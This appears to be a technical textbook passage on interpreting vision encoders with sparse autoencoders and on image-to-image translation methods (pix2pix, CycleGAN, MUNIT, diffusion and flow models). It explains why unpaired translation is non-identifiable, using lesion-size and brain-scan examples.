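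The features were also less selective than the main score suggests. When Klotz and colleagues checked attributes that the editor was supposed to leave unchanged, the matching features switched on or off in about 21 per cent of cases for the bird pictures and about 12 per cent for the scenes. Imperfect edits may explain part of this, since the researchers estimate that up to about a tenth of the bird pairs they had not inspected contain an error. The method also cannot assess features that have no matching annotation, which for medical images would exclude any pattern that radiologists don't already name.

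### Measures that disagree

Without annotations, researchers can ask a language model to describe a feature and test whether the description predicts its activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this test from text to images. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model caption each square. A language model received the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images and guessed what the squares had in common. It then used its guess to predict the activations in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

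The experiments covered three SAE designs, three encoders and three image collections, for 27 combinations in all. Explained variance was at least 0.89 in every combination, while the average description score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction was therefore not enough to make features easy to describe. However, the captions could also cause a low score, because they lose visual detail and the later steps depend on them.

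Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method with 16 people, who did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 usable images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The people and the model agreed to some extent, but two features are too few to validate a score for thousands of features.

Across the 27 combinations, the description score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including reconstruction error and the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that some dictionary directions overlapped more in the sparser SAEs. The linear representation hypothesis would suggest the opposite, that sparse codes go together with nearly perpendicular directions.

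This result is weaker evidence about the hypothesis than it seems, because some of these SAEs were barely sparse. About half of all entries were active at once in the basic design, and about a fifth in the TopK design. Good reconstruction is easy with so many directions in use. In the basic design, the largest overlap between two directions was also the same to four decimal places for all three image collections, which would be unlikely unless training had hardly moved the directions from their random starting values.

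### How much can random directions do?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial vectors of 100 entries, each a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, so that they knew the correct dictionary. They counted a feature as found if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE of the same size found 3 out of 3,200, although its explained variance was about 0.67.

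In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. TopK then found 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. The explained variance was again respectable, at 0.71. Missing rare features adds little to the total error, so an SAE could easily miss a disease that appears in one scan in ten thousand.

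Nobody knows the correct dictionary for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted, mostly using activations from the open language model Gemma 2. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at random values and only the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixes when each feature is active. A third version trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

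The third version came close to full training on every test. With JumpReLU SAEs, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for full training. With BatchTopK SAEs, its features had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. The score here is the accuracy of guessing whether a text activates the feature. The third version also matched full training in an editing test, which swaps features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

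But a direction in the third version isn't really random. If r is its random start, it can move to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The learned part can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with d, which is far from negligible when random directions in a space this large have cosines of around 0.02.

The completely random versions are a fairer test, and they did worse. With random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. A random encoder gave similar results. But when the researchers picked the single feature that best indicated a property of a text, such as its sentiment, random directions were 70 per cent accurate, the same as full training. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, one will often fit by luck. Finding a feature in a large dictionary that seems to track age is therefore weak evidence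 that the SAE has isolated age.

Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not SAEs in general. Stricter tests can distinguish trained SAEs from baselines, as Klotz and colleagues showed using edited pictures. However, their baseline was untrained SAEs, which are easier to beat than a trained encoder with random directions.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed and the size

Paulo and Belrose found that when two SAEs are trained on the same data from different random weights, many features in one have no close counterpart in the other (recounted in Li, 2026). If SAEs recovered the network's own features, the two dictionaries should be roughly the same. Earlier comparisons paired features whose directions were most alike. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li tested whether the two features in such a pair also have the same effect on the network.

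He trained five SAEs with different random starts in each of three settings, two with DINOv2 and one with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text. He removed a feature at one layer, recorded the change δ in the encoder's final output, and did the same with the matching feature from another SAE. A pair passed if

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ′ is the change from the matching feature and the sums run over the test images. A match that pushes the output in the same direction with half the strength has ε = 0.25 and just passes. Depending on the setting, 12 to 70 per cent of the 2,560 pairs did. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second SAE with random directions.

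These controls show that agreement between trained SAEs is not luck. They also show that a close match in direction isn't enough, because two features can point the same way and be active on different patches. Li derives the difference between what two features add to a layer as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.98 and r = 1, the difference is 0.14 if ρ is 0.95, but 0.63 if ρ is 0.7. Using this quantity with the same limit of 0.25, Li predicted the outcome correctly for at least 98.7 per cent of the pairs in each setting, without running the later layers. The SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, so larger training sets might give more stable features.

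Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In a larger dictionary, a feature for striped bellies may split into several narrower features, or a feature for dogs may stop responding to spaniels because another feature now responds to them. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely. Suppose "dog" and "spaniel" are perpendicular directions, and a picture of a spaniel contains each with strength 1. Using a separate entry for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single entry for the direction halfway between them gives √2, or about 1.41. For the same reason, two properties that usually occur together, such as age and brain shrinkage, can merge into one feature.

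In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't recover a network's basic parts. They inserted features from a large SAE into a smaller one and found that some added information the smaller one lacked, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, so the large SAE's features weren't elementary. Researchers therefore have to choose a dictionary size that suits their question.

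One proposed remedy for the instability is to restrict where the directions can go. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

An archetypal SAE keeps its directions within the region that the data span, whereas an ordinary SAE can place them anywhere. In tests on four vision models, small changes to the training data could alter an ordinary SAE's dictionary considerably. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The archetypal version reduced the instability. According to Li's summary, Brzozowski and Chung later traced the archetypal version's stability to how the SAE is initialised and to the measure used to score stability.

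A dictionary can be stable without being correct. For example, random directions would be perfectly stable if every researcher copied them from the same file. The restriction may also exclude some features. If every scan's vector has a positive amount of both age and ventricle size, so does every average of those vectors, and none of these averages can represent age alone.

Universal SAEs let researchers compare networks feature by feature. Thasarathan and colleagues train one SAE on several vision models together, so that the same entry of z corresponds to a direction in each model. However, some of the agreement between the models comes from the shared training. To show that two models use an entry in the same way, researchers would still have to remove it from each and compare the effects.

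## How does a network learn to translate between kinds of image?

The encoders in the previous sections turn an image into a vector. A translation network also has to produce a new image, which depends on the input only as far as training requires. We can therefore infer a lot from the loss about what such a network has learned and what training has left unconstrained.

### Paired images and blurry averages

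Suppose we train a network to turn T1-weighted scans into T2-weighted scans, using pairs of scans from the same patients. The simplest loss compares the network's output with the true T2-weighted scan, pixel by pixel. This works well where the input determines the output. But if a pixel could be 20, 30 or 220 with equal probability, the squared error is smallest at the mean, 90, which isn't one of the possible values. The absolute error (L1) is smallest at the median, 30. With either loss, the network learns to output a middle value for each pixel separately, which makes the image blurry and its colours greyish.

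*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* describes a system called pix2pix, which adds a second network to judge the result. The generator G translates the image. The discriminator D receives an input x together with either its true partner y or the generated image G(x), and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair is real. The adversarial loss is

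L_adv = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))]

where E is the average over the training images. Training adjusts D to raise this number and G to lower it. If D gives a true pair 0.9 and a generated pair 0.2, the loss is −0.33. If G improves until its pair gets 0.6, the loss falls to −1.02. The computer updates D and G in turn. To update G, it works out how each output pixel would have to change to raise D's score, and then how G's weights would have to change to produce those pixels. Blurry images are easy to recognise as fake, so G has to learn to make sharp ones.

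The full pix2pix loss is the adversarial loss L_adv plus 100 times the L1 error. The L1 term handles the overall layout, so the discriminator only needs to score overlapping patches of 70 × 70 pixels, and the system averages the scores. The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with direct connections between layers of the same size. These connections carry information about the positions of edges past the narrow middle of the network.

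To compare losses, the researchers generated street photographs from maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. A recognition network then labelled the generated photographs, and the researchers counted the pixels whose labels matched the original maps.

| Loss | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| L1 alone | 42% |
| Adversarial, D does not see the input | 22% |
| Adversarial, D sees the input | 57% |
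| L1 + adversarial, D does not see the input | 64% |
| L1 + adversarial, D sees the input | 66% |
| Real photographs | 80% |

In the second row, the generator produced nearly the same street for every input because the loss rewarded only realism. Adding L1 solved most of this problem, since it compares each output with the correct image.

The loss doesn't require the generator to produce the full range of possible outputs. When the researchers supplied random noise so that one input could give several outputs, the generator learned to ignore it. The adversarial loss also rewards plausible detail whether or not it is correct. In the reverse task of labelling real photographs, a network trained with L1 alone labelled 86 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 74 per cent for one trained with the adversarial loss alone. The adversarial network's label maps also included some small objects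 that weren't in the photographs.

### CycleGAN

Without pairs, there is no correct output for an L1 term to use. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a round trip. Their system, CycleGAN, has a generator G that turns horses (domain X) into zebras (domain Y) and a generator F that turns zebras into horses. The discriminator D_Y distinguishes real zebras from G's outputs, and D_X does the same for horses. Each generator has an adversarial loss. For G it is

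L_adv(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

D_Y sees a single image, never a pair, so this term only makes G's outputs look like zebras as a group. The cycle loss ties each output to its input:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, which programs usually divide by the number of pixels. An optional identity loss penalises a generator for changing an image that is already in its target domain:

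L_id = E‖G(y) − y‖₁ + E‖F(x) − x‖₁

The total, with the weights from the paper, is

L = L_adv(G, D_Y) + L_adv(F, D_X) + 10 L_cyc + 5 L_id

In practice, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared differences, which made training more stable. G then minimises (D_Y(G(x)) − 1)². One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The computer picks a horse x and a zebra y at random.
2. It calculates the translations G(x) and F(y), the round trips F(G(x)) and G(F(y)) and, if the identity loss is in use, G(y) and F(x).
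3. It keeps the discriminators fixed and adjusts G and F together to lower the total loss. If D_Y gives the false zebra 0.3, for example, the adversarial part for G is 0.49. If the average pixel of the returned horse is off by 0.05, the cycle part for that horse is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.
4. It keeps the generators fixed and adjusts D_Y to give the real zebra a score near 1 and a false one a score near 0. The false zebra comes from a store of the last 50 translations, which stops the two networks from chasing each other's latest change. D_X gets the same treatment with horses.

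The computer repeats this for 200 passes through the training images, about a thousand per domain for the horses and zebras.

Zhu and colleagues tested the terms separately on the street scenes, for which the true pairs were known. When CycleGAN turned photographs into label maps, the full system labelled 58 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 53 per cent for the adversarial loss alone. The second figure is misleading because, without the cycle loss, the network produced the same label map for every photograph. Streets have similar layouts, so one typical map can be right for half the pixels. Averaged over the kinds of object, accuracy was 22 per cent for the full system and 11 per cent without the cycle loss. The cycle loss made little difference when turning label maps into photographs (52 against 51 per cent of pixels). Pix2pix, trained on pairs, reached 71 per cent for labels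 to photographs and 85 per cent for photographs to labels.

The cycle loss requires only that F can undo whatever G does, so several translations can satisfy it. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and without the identity loss it often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. Both changes can be reversed, so they can satisfy the cycle loss. F may also recover details from traces in G(x) that a person would not notice. The identity loss helped keep the paintings' colours, but it trains G only on photographs, so it affects how G translates paintings only to the extent that paintings resemble photographs.

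CycleGAN was best at changing colours and textures. When the task was to turn dogs into cats, which have differently shaped heads, it made only minimal changes.

### A shared latent space

Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, assumed instead that corresponding images have the same latent code. A code might stand for "car in front, trees in back", with one decoder to draw the scene in sun and another to draw it in rain. Their system, UNIT, has an encoder E and a decoder G for each domain. To translate an image x₁ from the first domain into the second, it computes

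z = E₁(x₁) + noise

x₁→₂ = G₂(z)

The loss has four parts. Each encoder and decoder must reconstruct images from their own domain, the codes must stay close to a standard Gaussian distribution, translated images must be hard for a discriminator to distinguish from real ones, and an image translated to the other domain and back must match the original. The two encoders also share the weights of their last layers, and the two decoders share the weights of their first layers.

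If corresponding images have the same code, round trips work automatically. But working round trips don't guarantee a common code, because two networks can undo each other's changes without one. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a common code either, as Liu and colleagues point out, since the same entry of z could mean one thing in sunny images and another in rainy ones. They rely on adversarial training to align the meanings, but the discriminators never see matched pairs.

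They measured the benefit by turning satellite images into maps and counting the pixels whose colour was close to that of the true map. The full system got 60.0 per cent right. Removing weight sharing and the reconstruction term together lowered this to 56.9 per cent, and removing the cycle loss instead lowered it to 56.8 per cent. The two constraints helped about equally, but the problem was far from solved even with both. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020) likewise describes unpaired translation as ill-posed even with cycle consistency or a shared latent space.

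### What "content" means in MUNIT

A winter photograph doesn't determine what the weather was like in summer, so a translator should be able to give several answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, divided the code into content c, which both domains share, and style s, which is specific to one domain. To translate, their system (MUNIT) keeps the content and draws a new style at random, or takes one from an example picture:

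x₁→₂ = G₂(c₁, s₂)

The loss rewards realistic translations and accurate reconstructions, as in UNIT. MUNIT also encodes the translated image again and compares the result with the codes that went in:

L_content = E‖E₂ᶜ(x₁→₂) − c₁‖₁

L_style = E‖E₂ˢ(x₁→₂) − s₂‖₁

where E₂ᶜ and E₂ˢ are the second domain's content and style encoders. The style term prevents the decoder from ignoring the random style, as pix2pix's generator ignored its noise. When the researchers removed it in a test that turned outlines into shoes, a measure of variety among the outputs fell from 0.109 to 0.070. CycleGAN scored 0.010. An ordinary cycle loss would have worked against variety, because Huang and colleagues proved that it forces the translation to have a single output per input. MUNIT's losses imply only a weaker version, in which an image returns to itself if the system translates it back with its original style.

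The two encoders have different designs, which influences what each can represent. The content encoder keeps a grid of positions but repeatedly rescales each of its channels to the same mean and spread. The style encoder averages over all positions, so it keeps little information about where things are. In the decoder, the style sets a new spread γ and mean β for each channel:

new value = γ (old value − channel mean) / channel spread + β

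In MUNIT, Huang and colleagues define content as the spatial structure of a picture and style as the way it is rendered. But when they translated house cats into dogs, the animal's shape changed considerably and mainly its pose survived. Its species was therefore part of what changed, although most people would call the animal the content of the picture. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also uses MUNIT, but describes content as high-level features such as the image's label, and style as incidental variation, which would almost reverse the two terms for cats and dogs. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) calls the vague definition of content MUNIT's major drawback.

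In all these systems, "content" is whatever the design and the data lead the network to keep. Huang and colleagues proved that at the minimum of their loss, content codes have the same distribution in both domains. Suppose an archive of diseased brains has twice as many eighty-year-olds as an archive of healthy ones. If the content code recorded age exactly, its distribution would differ between the two archives. At the minimum, therefore, age could not belong entirely to the content, even though a doctor would want the translation to preserve it.

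Labels can make a code represent something people chose. *Decomposing Normal and Abnormal Features of Medical Images into Discrete Latent Codes* (Kobayashi, Hataya and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained with outlines of tumours as labels to divide brain scans into a code for normal anatomy and a code for abnormalities. The boundary between normal and abnormal isn't always clear, because a growing tumour also compresses and invades the tissue around it.

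### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models generate images without a discriminator. During training, the computer takes a clean image x₀ and adds random noise z, one Gaussian number per pixel, at a strength σ:

x_σ = x₀ + σz

A network n receives the noisy image and the noise strength, and learns to predict the noise:

loss = E‖n(x_σ, σ) − z‖²

If a pixel has a value of 100, σ is 50 and z is 0.8, the noisy value is 140. A network that predicts 0.7 would estimate the clean value as 140 − 50 × 0.7 = 105. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves to a slightly lower strength σ′:

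x_σ′ = x_σ − (σ² − σ′²) n(x_σ, σ) / σ + √(σ² − σ′²) z′

where z′ is fresh noise. A squared-error loss favours averages, so a single jump from heavy noise to a clean image would give a blur. In small steps, each result narrows down the images that are still plausible, and the average at the next step is over fewer of them.

This loss teaches the network what one domain looks like, but not how to translate between domains. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple way to use such a network for editing. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a rough picture made of coloured strokes, then runs the usual denoising from there. To translate horses into zebras in the same way, we would add noise to a picture of a horse and remove it with a model trained on zebras.

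The amount of noise determines how much of the input survives. Suppose a 10 × 10 pixel region is 50 units brighter than its surroundings, and the noise has a strength of 100. The noise hides the difference in any single pixel, but averaging over all 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 10, so the region still stands out. SDEdit therefore tends to keep large shapes and colours and to replace fine detail, including details the user wanted to keep. More noise gives more realistic images that are less faithful to the input. On a scale where 0 is no noise and 1 is pure noise, Meng and colleagues found that 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs.

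### Editing with words

Text-to-image models are diffusion models whose denoising network also receives a written prompt. Changing one word of the prompt usually changes the whole picture, even if the starting noise is the same. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, traced the layout to cross-attention, the layers where image positions take in information from words. The queries come from the image and the keys and values from the words, so the attention weights for each word form a map of where in the picture it acts. Prompt-to-Prompt generates two pictures in parallel from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the edited version. At each denoising step, it copies the maps from the first run into the second but keeps the second run's values. If the prompt changes from "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car",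 information about the car flows to the positions where the bicycle was.

Copying the maps at every step is too strict when the new object has a different shape, and in one example the car came out as a bicycle. Hertz and colleagues therefore stopped copying partway through, since the early steps settle most of the layout. When the new prompt added a phrase, they copied only the maps of the words that both prompts share. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect of a single word, such as "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball", by scaling its map.

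The method needs no training. It is a form of activation patching, and its results are causal evidence that these maps help control the layout. But it works directly only on pictures the model has generated. For a real photograph, the user must first find noise from which the model would reproduce it (inversion), and this can fail.

*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) avoided inversion by returning to paired training. The language model GPT-3 wrote editing instructions and matching captions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion, with the help of Prompt-to-Prompt, produced a before and an after picture for each edit. A diffusion model then learned to produce the second picture from the first and the instruction, and could edit real photographs in seconds. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) classifies this as full supervision, but the target pictures were themselves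 generated. The model therefore learned which parts of a picture to preserve based on what stayed the same in the generated pairs.

### Bridges and flows

A standard diffusion model starts from noise, even if we already have an image to translate. *Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models* (2023) describes a process that starts from the input image instead. In a simple version, called a Brownian bridge, the training images between an input a and its true partner b are

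x_t = (1 − t)a + tb + s√(t(1 − t)) z

where t runs from 0 to 1 and s sets the amount of noise. The noise vanishes at both ends and is strongest in the middle. If a pixel is 100 in the T1-weighted scan and 180 in the T2-weighted one, its value halfway is 140 plus noise. The network learns to estimate the direction towards b, and at test time the computer starts at a and follows these estimates.

The loss requires matched pairs, and both images must have the same number of pixel values, as *Structured Diffusion Bridges* (2026) notes. Adding fresh noise during sampling can produce several outputs for one input. A deterministic sampler always produces the same output for a given input, which is useful for medical scans, but according to *Deterministic Image-to-Image Translation via Denoising Brownian Bridge Models with Dual Approximators* (2025) it tends to lose fine detail.

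Flow matching removes the noise along the path altogether. It takes a starting point a and an end point b, places x_t on the straight line between them, and trains a network v to predict the velocity:

x_t = (1 − t)a + tb

loss = E‖v(x_t, t) − (b − a)‖²

To produce an image, the computer starts at *a* and moves in small steps in the direction *v* gives. Image generators usually take *a* from pure noise, but *a* can also come from another domain.

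A flow between two domains can lose the pairing even if the training pairs are correct. Fluid in the brain, for example, is dark on T1-weighted scans and bright on T2-weighted ones. Suppose each image is a single pixel, and a value near 20 should become 200 while a value near 200 should become 20. Halfway, both paths are at 110, one with velocity +180 and the other with −180, and the network learns the average, which is zero. Paths in a deterministic flow cannot cross, so they turn back, and dark pixels stay dark. The outputs have the right overall distribution, but each is wrong. Giving v the original image a as an extra input solves the problem, because the network can then distinguish the two paths. *Bidirectional Diffusion Bridge Models* (2025) points out more generally that flows between two domains, and the related Schrödinger bridges, mainly match the distributions rather than preserve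 the pairing between images.

### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

General image editors have mostly followed InstructPix2Pix, giving one large model both a picture and a written instruction. FLUX.1 Kontext, released by Black Forest Labs in 2025, does this with flow matching. By contrast, OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Companies often publish little about how their editors work, so a ranking of products wouldn't show which design is best.

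Medical imaging has no equally clear favourite, and the choice depends largely on the data. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues described CycleGAN as widely used in the field. Diffusion models and bridges have since become serious alternatives, particularly where hospitals have aligned image pairs. People disagree about whether they are worth the extra computation, even for a standard task such as turning T1-weighted scans into T2-weighted ones, as the title of *Do We Really Need Diffusion?* suggests.

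## Does training determine which translation is learned?

Mistakes like CycleGAN's swap of trees and buildings happen because there is usually more than one way to turn one collection of images into another, and unpaired training doesn't specify which one we want.

Let g* be the translation we want from domain X to domain Y, and let m be an invertible map that reshuffles the images in X without changing their distribution. Applying m before g* does not change the distribution of the outputs, so the combined map g*∘m matches the distribution of Y exactly as well as g* does. However, it translates each image as if it were a different one.

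Mathematicians call m a measure-preserving automorphism. For example, on a bell curve with mean μ, m(x) = 2μ − x mirrors every value around the mean and leaves the curve unchanged. Another example is the rotation of percentiles that made disentanglement impossible without extra information.

### Lesions that grow by five millimetres

Take two archives of brain scans and reduce each scan to one number, the diameter of a lesion in millimetres. In the first archive, the sizes follow N(10, 2²), a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The second archive shows comparable patients a year later, when every lesion has grown by 5 mm, so the sizes follow N(15, 2²). The map we want is g*(x) = x + 5. Mirroring the early sizes first gives

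g*(m(x)) = (20 − x) + 5 = 25 − x

The translation 25 − x also gives a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2 across the archive, but it is wrong for an individual patient unless the lesion measures exactly 10 mm.

| Early size | True later size | 25 − x |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 13 | 18 | 12 |

CycleGAN's cycle loss can't separate the true map from the mirrored map, 25 − x, because the mirrored map is its own inverse: 7 becomes 18, and 25 − 18 is 7 again. The identity loss, which here measures how much each map changes the later sizes, barely separates them. The true map changes every later size by 5 mm, while the mirrored map changes a later size y by |25 − 2y|, which averages about 5.4 mm. The figures are the same for the maps in the other direction.

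### How all exact solutions are related

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, proved that the lesion example is typical. Suppose the generators G and F have zero loss without the identity term. Their outputs then match the target distributions, and F(G(x)) = x and G(F(y)) = y. Now replace them with

G′(x) = G(m(x))

F′(y) = m⁻¹(F(y))

The round trips still work:

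F′(G′(x)) = m⁻¹(F(G(m(x)))) = m⁻¹(m(x)) = x

G′(F′(y)) = G(m(m⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y

The distributions also still match, because neither m nor m⁻¹ changes the distribution of X. The new pair therefore has zero loss too. It differs from the original pair unless m leaves every image unchanged, because applying F to both sides of G(m(x)) = G(x) gives m(x) = x.

Conversely, given one exact solution G and F, every other exact solution comes from applying an automorphism of X before G. For any other exact solution G′ and F′, define m(x) = F(G′(x)). This map goes from X to Y and back by two invertible steps that match the distributions, so it is a measure-preserving automorphism of X, and G(m(x)) = G(F(G′(x))) = G′(x). There are therefore exactly as many exact solutions as automorphisms.

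Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that a single number, such as lesion size, has at most one smooth automorphism besides the one that changes nothing. The lesion example therefore has only two smooth solutions, x + 5 and 25 − x. Two independent Gaussian properties allow infinitely many solutions, because the earlier rotation works at any angle. Moriakov and colleagues extended this to images, showing that if a smooth, invertible generator can produce a domain's images from Gaussian numbers, every rotation of those numbers yields a smooth automorphism of the images. Shrestha and Fu (2024) showed in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that, under weaker conditions, at least one continuous automorphism exists besides the one that changes nothing.

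Adding the identity loss changes the total, and Moriakov and colleagues calculated by how much at most. If L includes the identity loss with weight α, then

L(G′, F′) ≤ max(C, 1) L(G, F) + 2α E‖m(x) − x‖

where C is the most that m⁻¹ can stretch a distance. For the lesions, C is 1 and the average of |m(x) − x| is 3.2. The true map has a loss of 10α, so the bound for the mirrored map is 16.4α, and its actual loss is 10.8α. If two domains look very different, even the correct map has a large identity loss, and a reshuffling may add comparatively little. Moriakov and colleagues therefore advise against using CycleGAN between substantially different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

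### Permuted digits and flipped brains

A network won't necessarily learn a wrong solution just because one exists. To test whether it does, Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between two sets of handwritten digits drawn from the same collection. The natural solution is to leave every image unchanged. But according to a separately trained digit classifier, the network mostly permuted the digits, for example by turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

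Their explanation is that a network may encode which digit an image shows separately from the handwriting. If the digits are about equally common, any of the 3,628,800 ways to permute them leaves the distribution nearly unchanged. An identity loss would in principle prevent the network from permuting the digits here, because every input already belongs to the target domain, but in a real task the two domains differ.

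Their other experiment used T1-weighted brain scans and FLAIR scans, on which the fluid around the brain appears dark. Brains are nearly symmetric, so flipping a scan from left to right should hardly affect the distribution. The network had not learned to flip scans, but the researchers flipped its outputs after training and recalculated the loss. Because they knew each scan's true partner, they could also measure the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher the closer an output is to the correct image. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for translation from T1-weighted to FLAIR.

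| Weight of identity loss | Loss | Loss after flip | PSNR | PSNR after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, the flip raised the loss by only about a fifth, even though the squared error grew about sevenfold (a drop of 8.4 decibels). A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation. With the identity loss, flipping raised the loss much more, but the unflipped outputs hardly improved. The identity loss would also be much less effective against a mistake like the mirrored lesion sizes, because changing one lesion affects only a few pixels, while a flip moves the whole brain.

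### Why unpaired translation often works anyway

CycleGAN's zebras usually stand where the horses stood, although the loss would allow the network to exchange one animal for another. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the network's design strongly influences which translation is learned. Their digit network, which passed each image through a narrow middle layer with no direct connections around it, permuted the digits. Their brain-scan networks were U-Nets, which have such connections, and they kept left and right in place. These results fit the explanation, but the images and the task also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

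A network can also be biased towards small changes. Suppose it computes its output as the input plus a learned correction, G(x) = x + r(x). For the lesions, the true map needs the constant correction r = 5, while the mirrored map needs r = 25 − 2x. If the weights start near zero, so that the network initially returns its input, the constant correction is easier to learn.

This bias helps only if the wanted translation is a small change. Shrestha and colleagues used upright digits as one domain and digits rotated by 90 degrees as the other. The correct translation is simple, but it moves nearly every stroke. CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT all turned digits into rotated versions of different digits, so UNIT's shared code and MUNIT's division into content and style didn't prevent the problem. Moriakov and colleagues had expected that a similar design wouldn't prevent it either, because an extra loss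 that compares codes excludes only the reshufflings that change those codes.

Optimal transport makes the preference for small changes explicit. The designer chooses a cost c(x, y) for turning x into y, and training searches for the map with the lowest average cost among those whose outputs match the target distribution. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) argues that the problem must include information about the task, and proposes supplying it through this cost and the representation on which the cost is calculated.

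If the cost is the squared distance, it is 25 for the true lesion map and 41 for the mirrored map, a much clearer difference than the identity loss gave. The plain distance is a worse choice because it can give different maps the same cost. Turning 9 into 14 and 10 into 15 gives 5 + 5 = 10, and turning 9 into 15 and 10 into 14 gives 6 + 4 = 10.

But the map that optimal transport selects can be the wrong one. In the earlier example of fluid in the brain, it leaves dark pixels dark, although they should become bright. If small lesions became the largest ones, optimal transport would still select x + 5. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, point out that it is generally unclear whether the wanted map is the optimal one. In their test with photographs of faces and cartoon faces, pairing the images in each training batch by optimal transport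 did not improve a flow model. A measure of the difference in content between input and output stayed at 0.66.

### Matching subgroups separately

Labels can rule out some reshufflings without paired images. Suppose half of the patients are young, with early lesion sizes of N(8, 2²), and half are old, with sizes of N(12, 2²). The combined sizes are still symmetric around 10, so 25 − x still matches the two archives as a whole. However, it maps young patients' sizes to N(17, 2²), while young patients in the second archive have sizes of N(13, 2²). A discriminator given only young patients' scans can detect the difference.

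Diversified distribution matching, which Shrestha and Fu introduced in 2024, trains one pair of generators on all images, with separate discriminators for each group, and keeps the cycle loss. The labels that define the groups must describe something the translation should preserve, and the user needs them only during training. Shrestha and Fu suggest using CLIP to label images that have no labels.

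They assume that every image has exactly one correct partner in the other domain and that both partners belong to the same group. The groups must also be diverse enough that, for any two separate regions A and B of the space of images, an image from at least one group has a different probability of falling in A than in B. Under these conditions, the correct translation is the only exact solution.

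To see why, suppose a continuous reshuffling m preserved every group's distribution but moved some image x. Then m would map a small enough region A around x to a region B that doesn't overlap with A. Since m preserves the distributions, images from each group would be exactly as likely to fall in A as in B, which the diversity condition rules out.

Groups can differ and still leave the translation undetermined. If young patients' lesions followed N(10, 1²) and old patients' followed N(10, 3²), both distributions would be symmetric around 10, so mirroring would preserve both. One sufficiently diverse pair of groups is enough to determine the translation. Four groups form six pairs, so adding labels quickly improves the chances of having such a pair.

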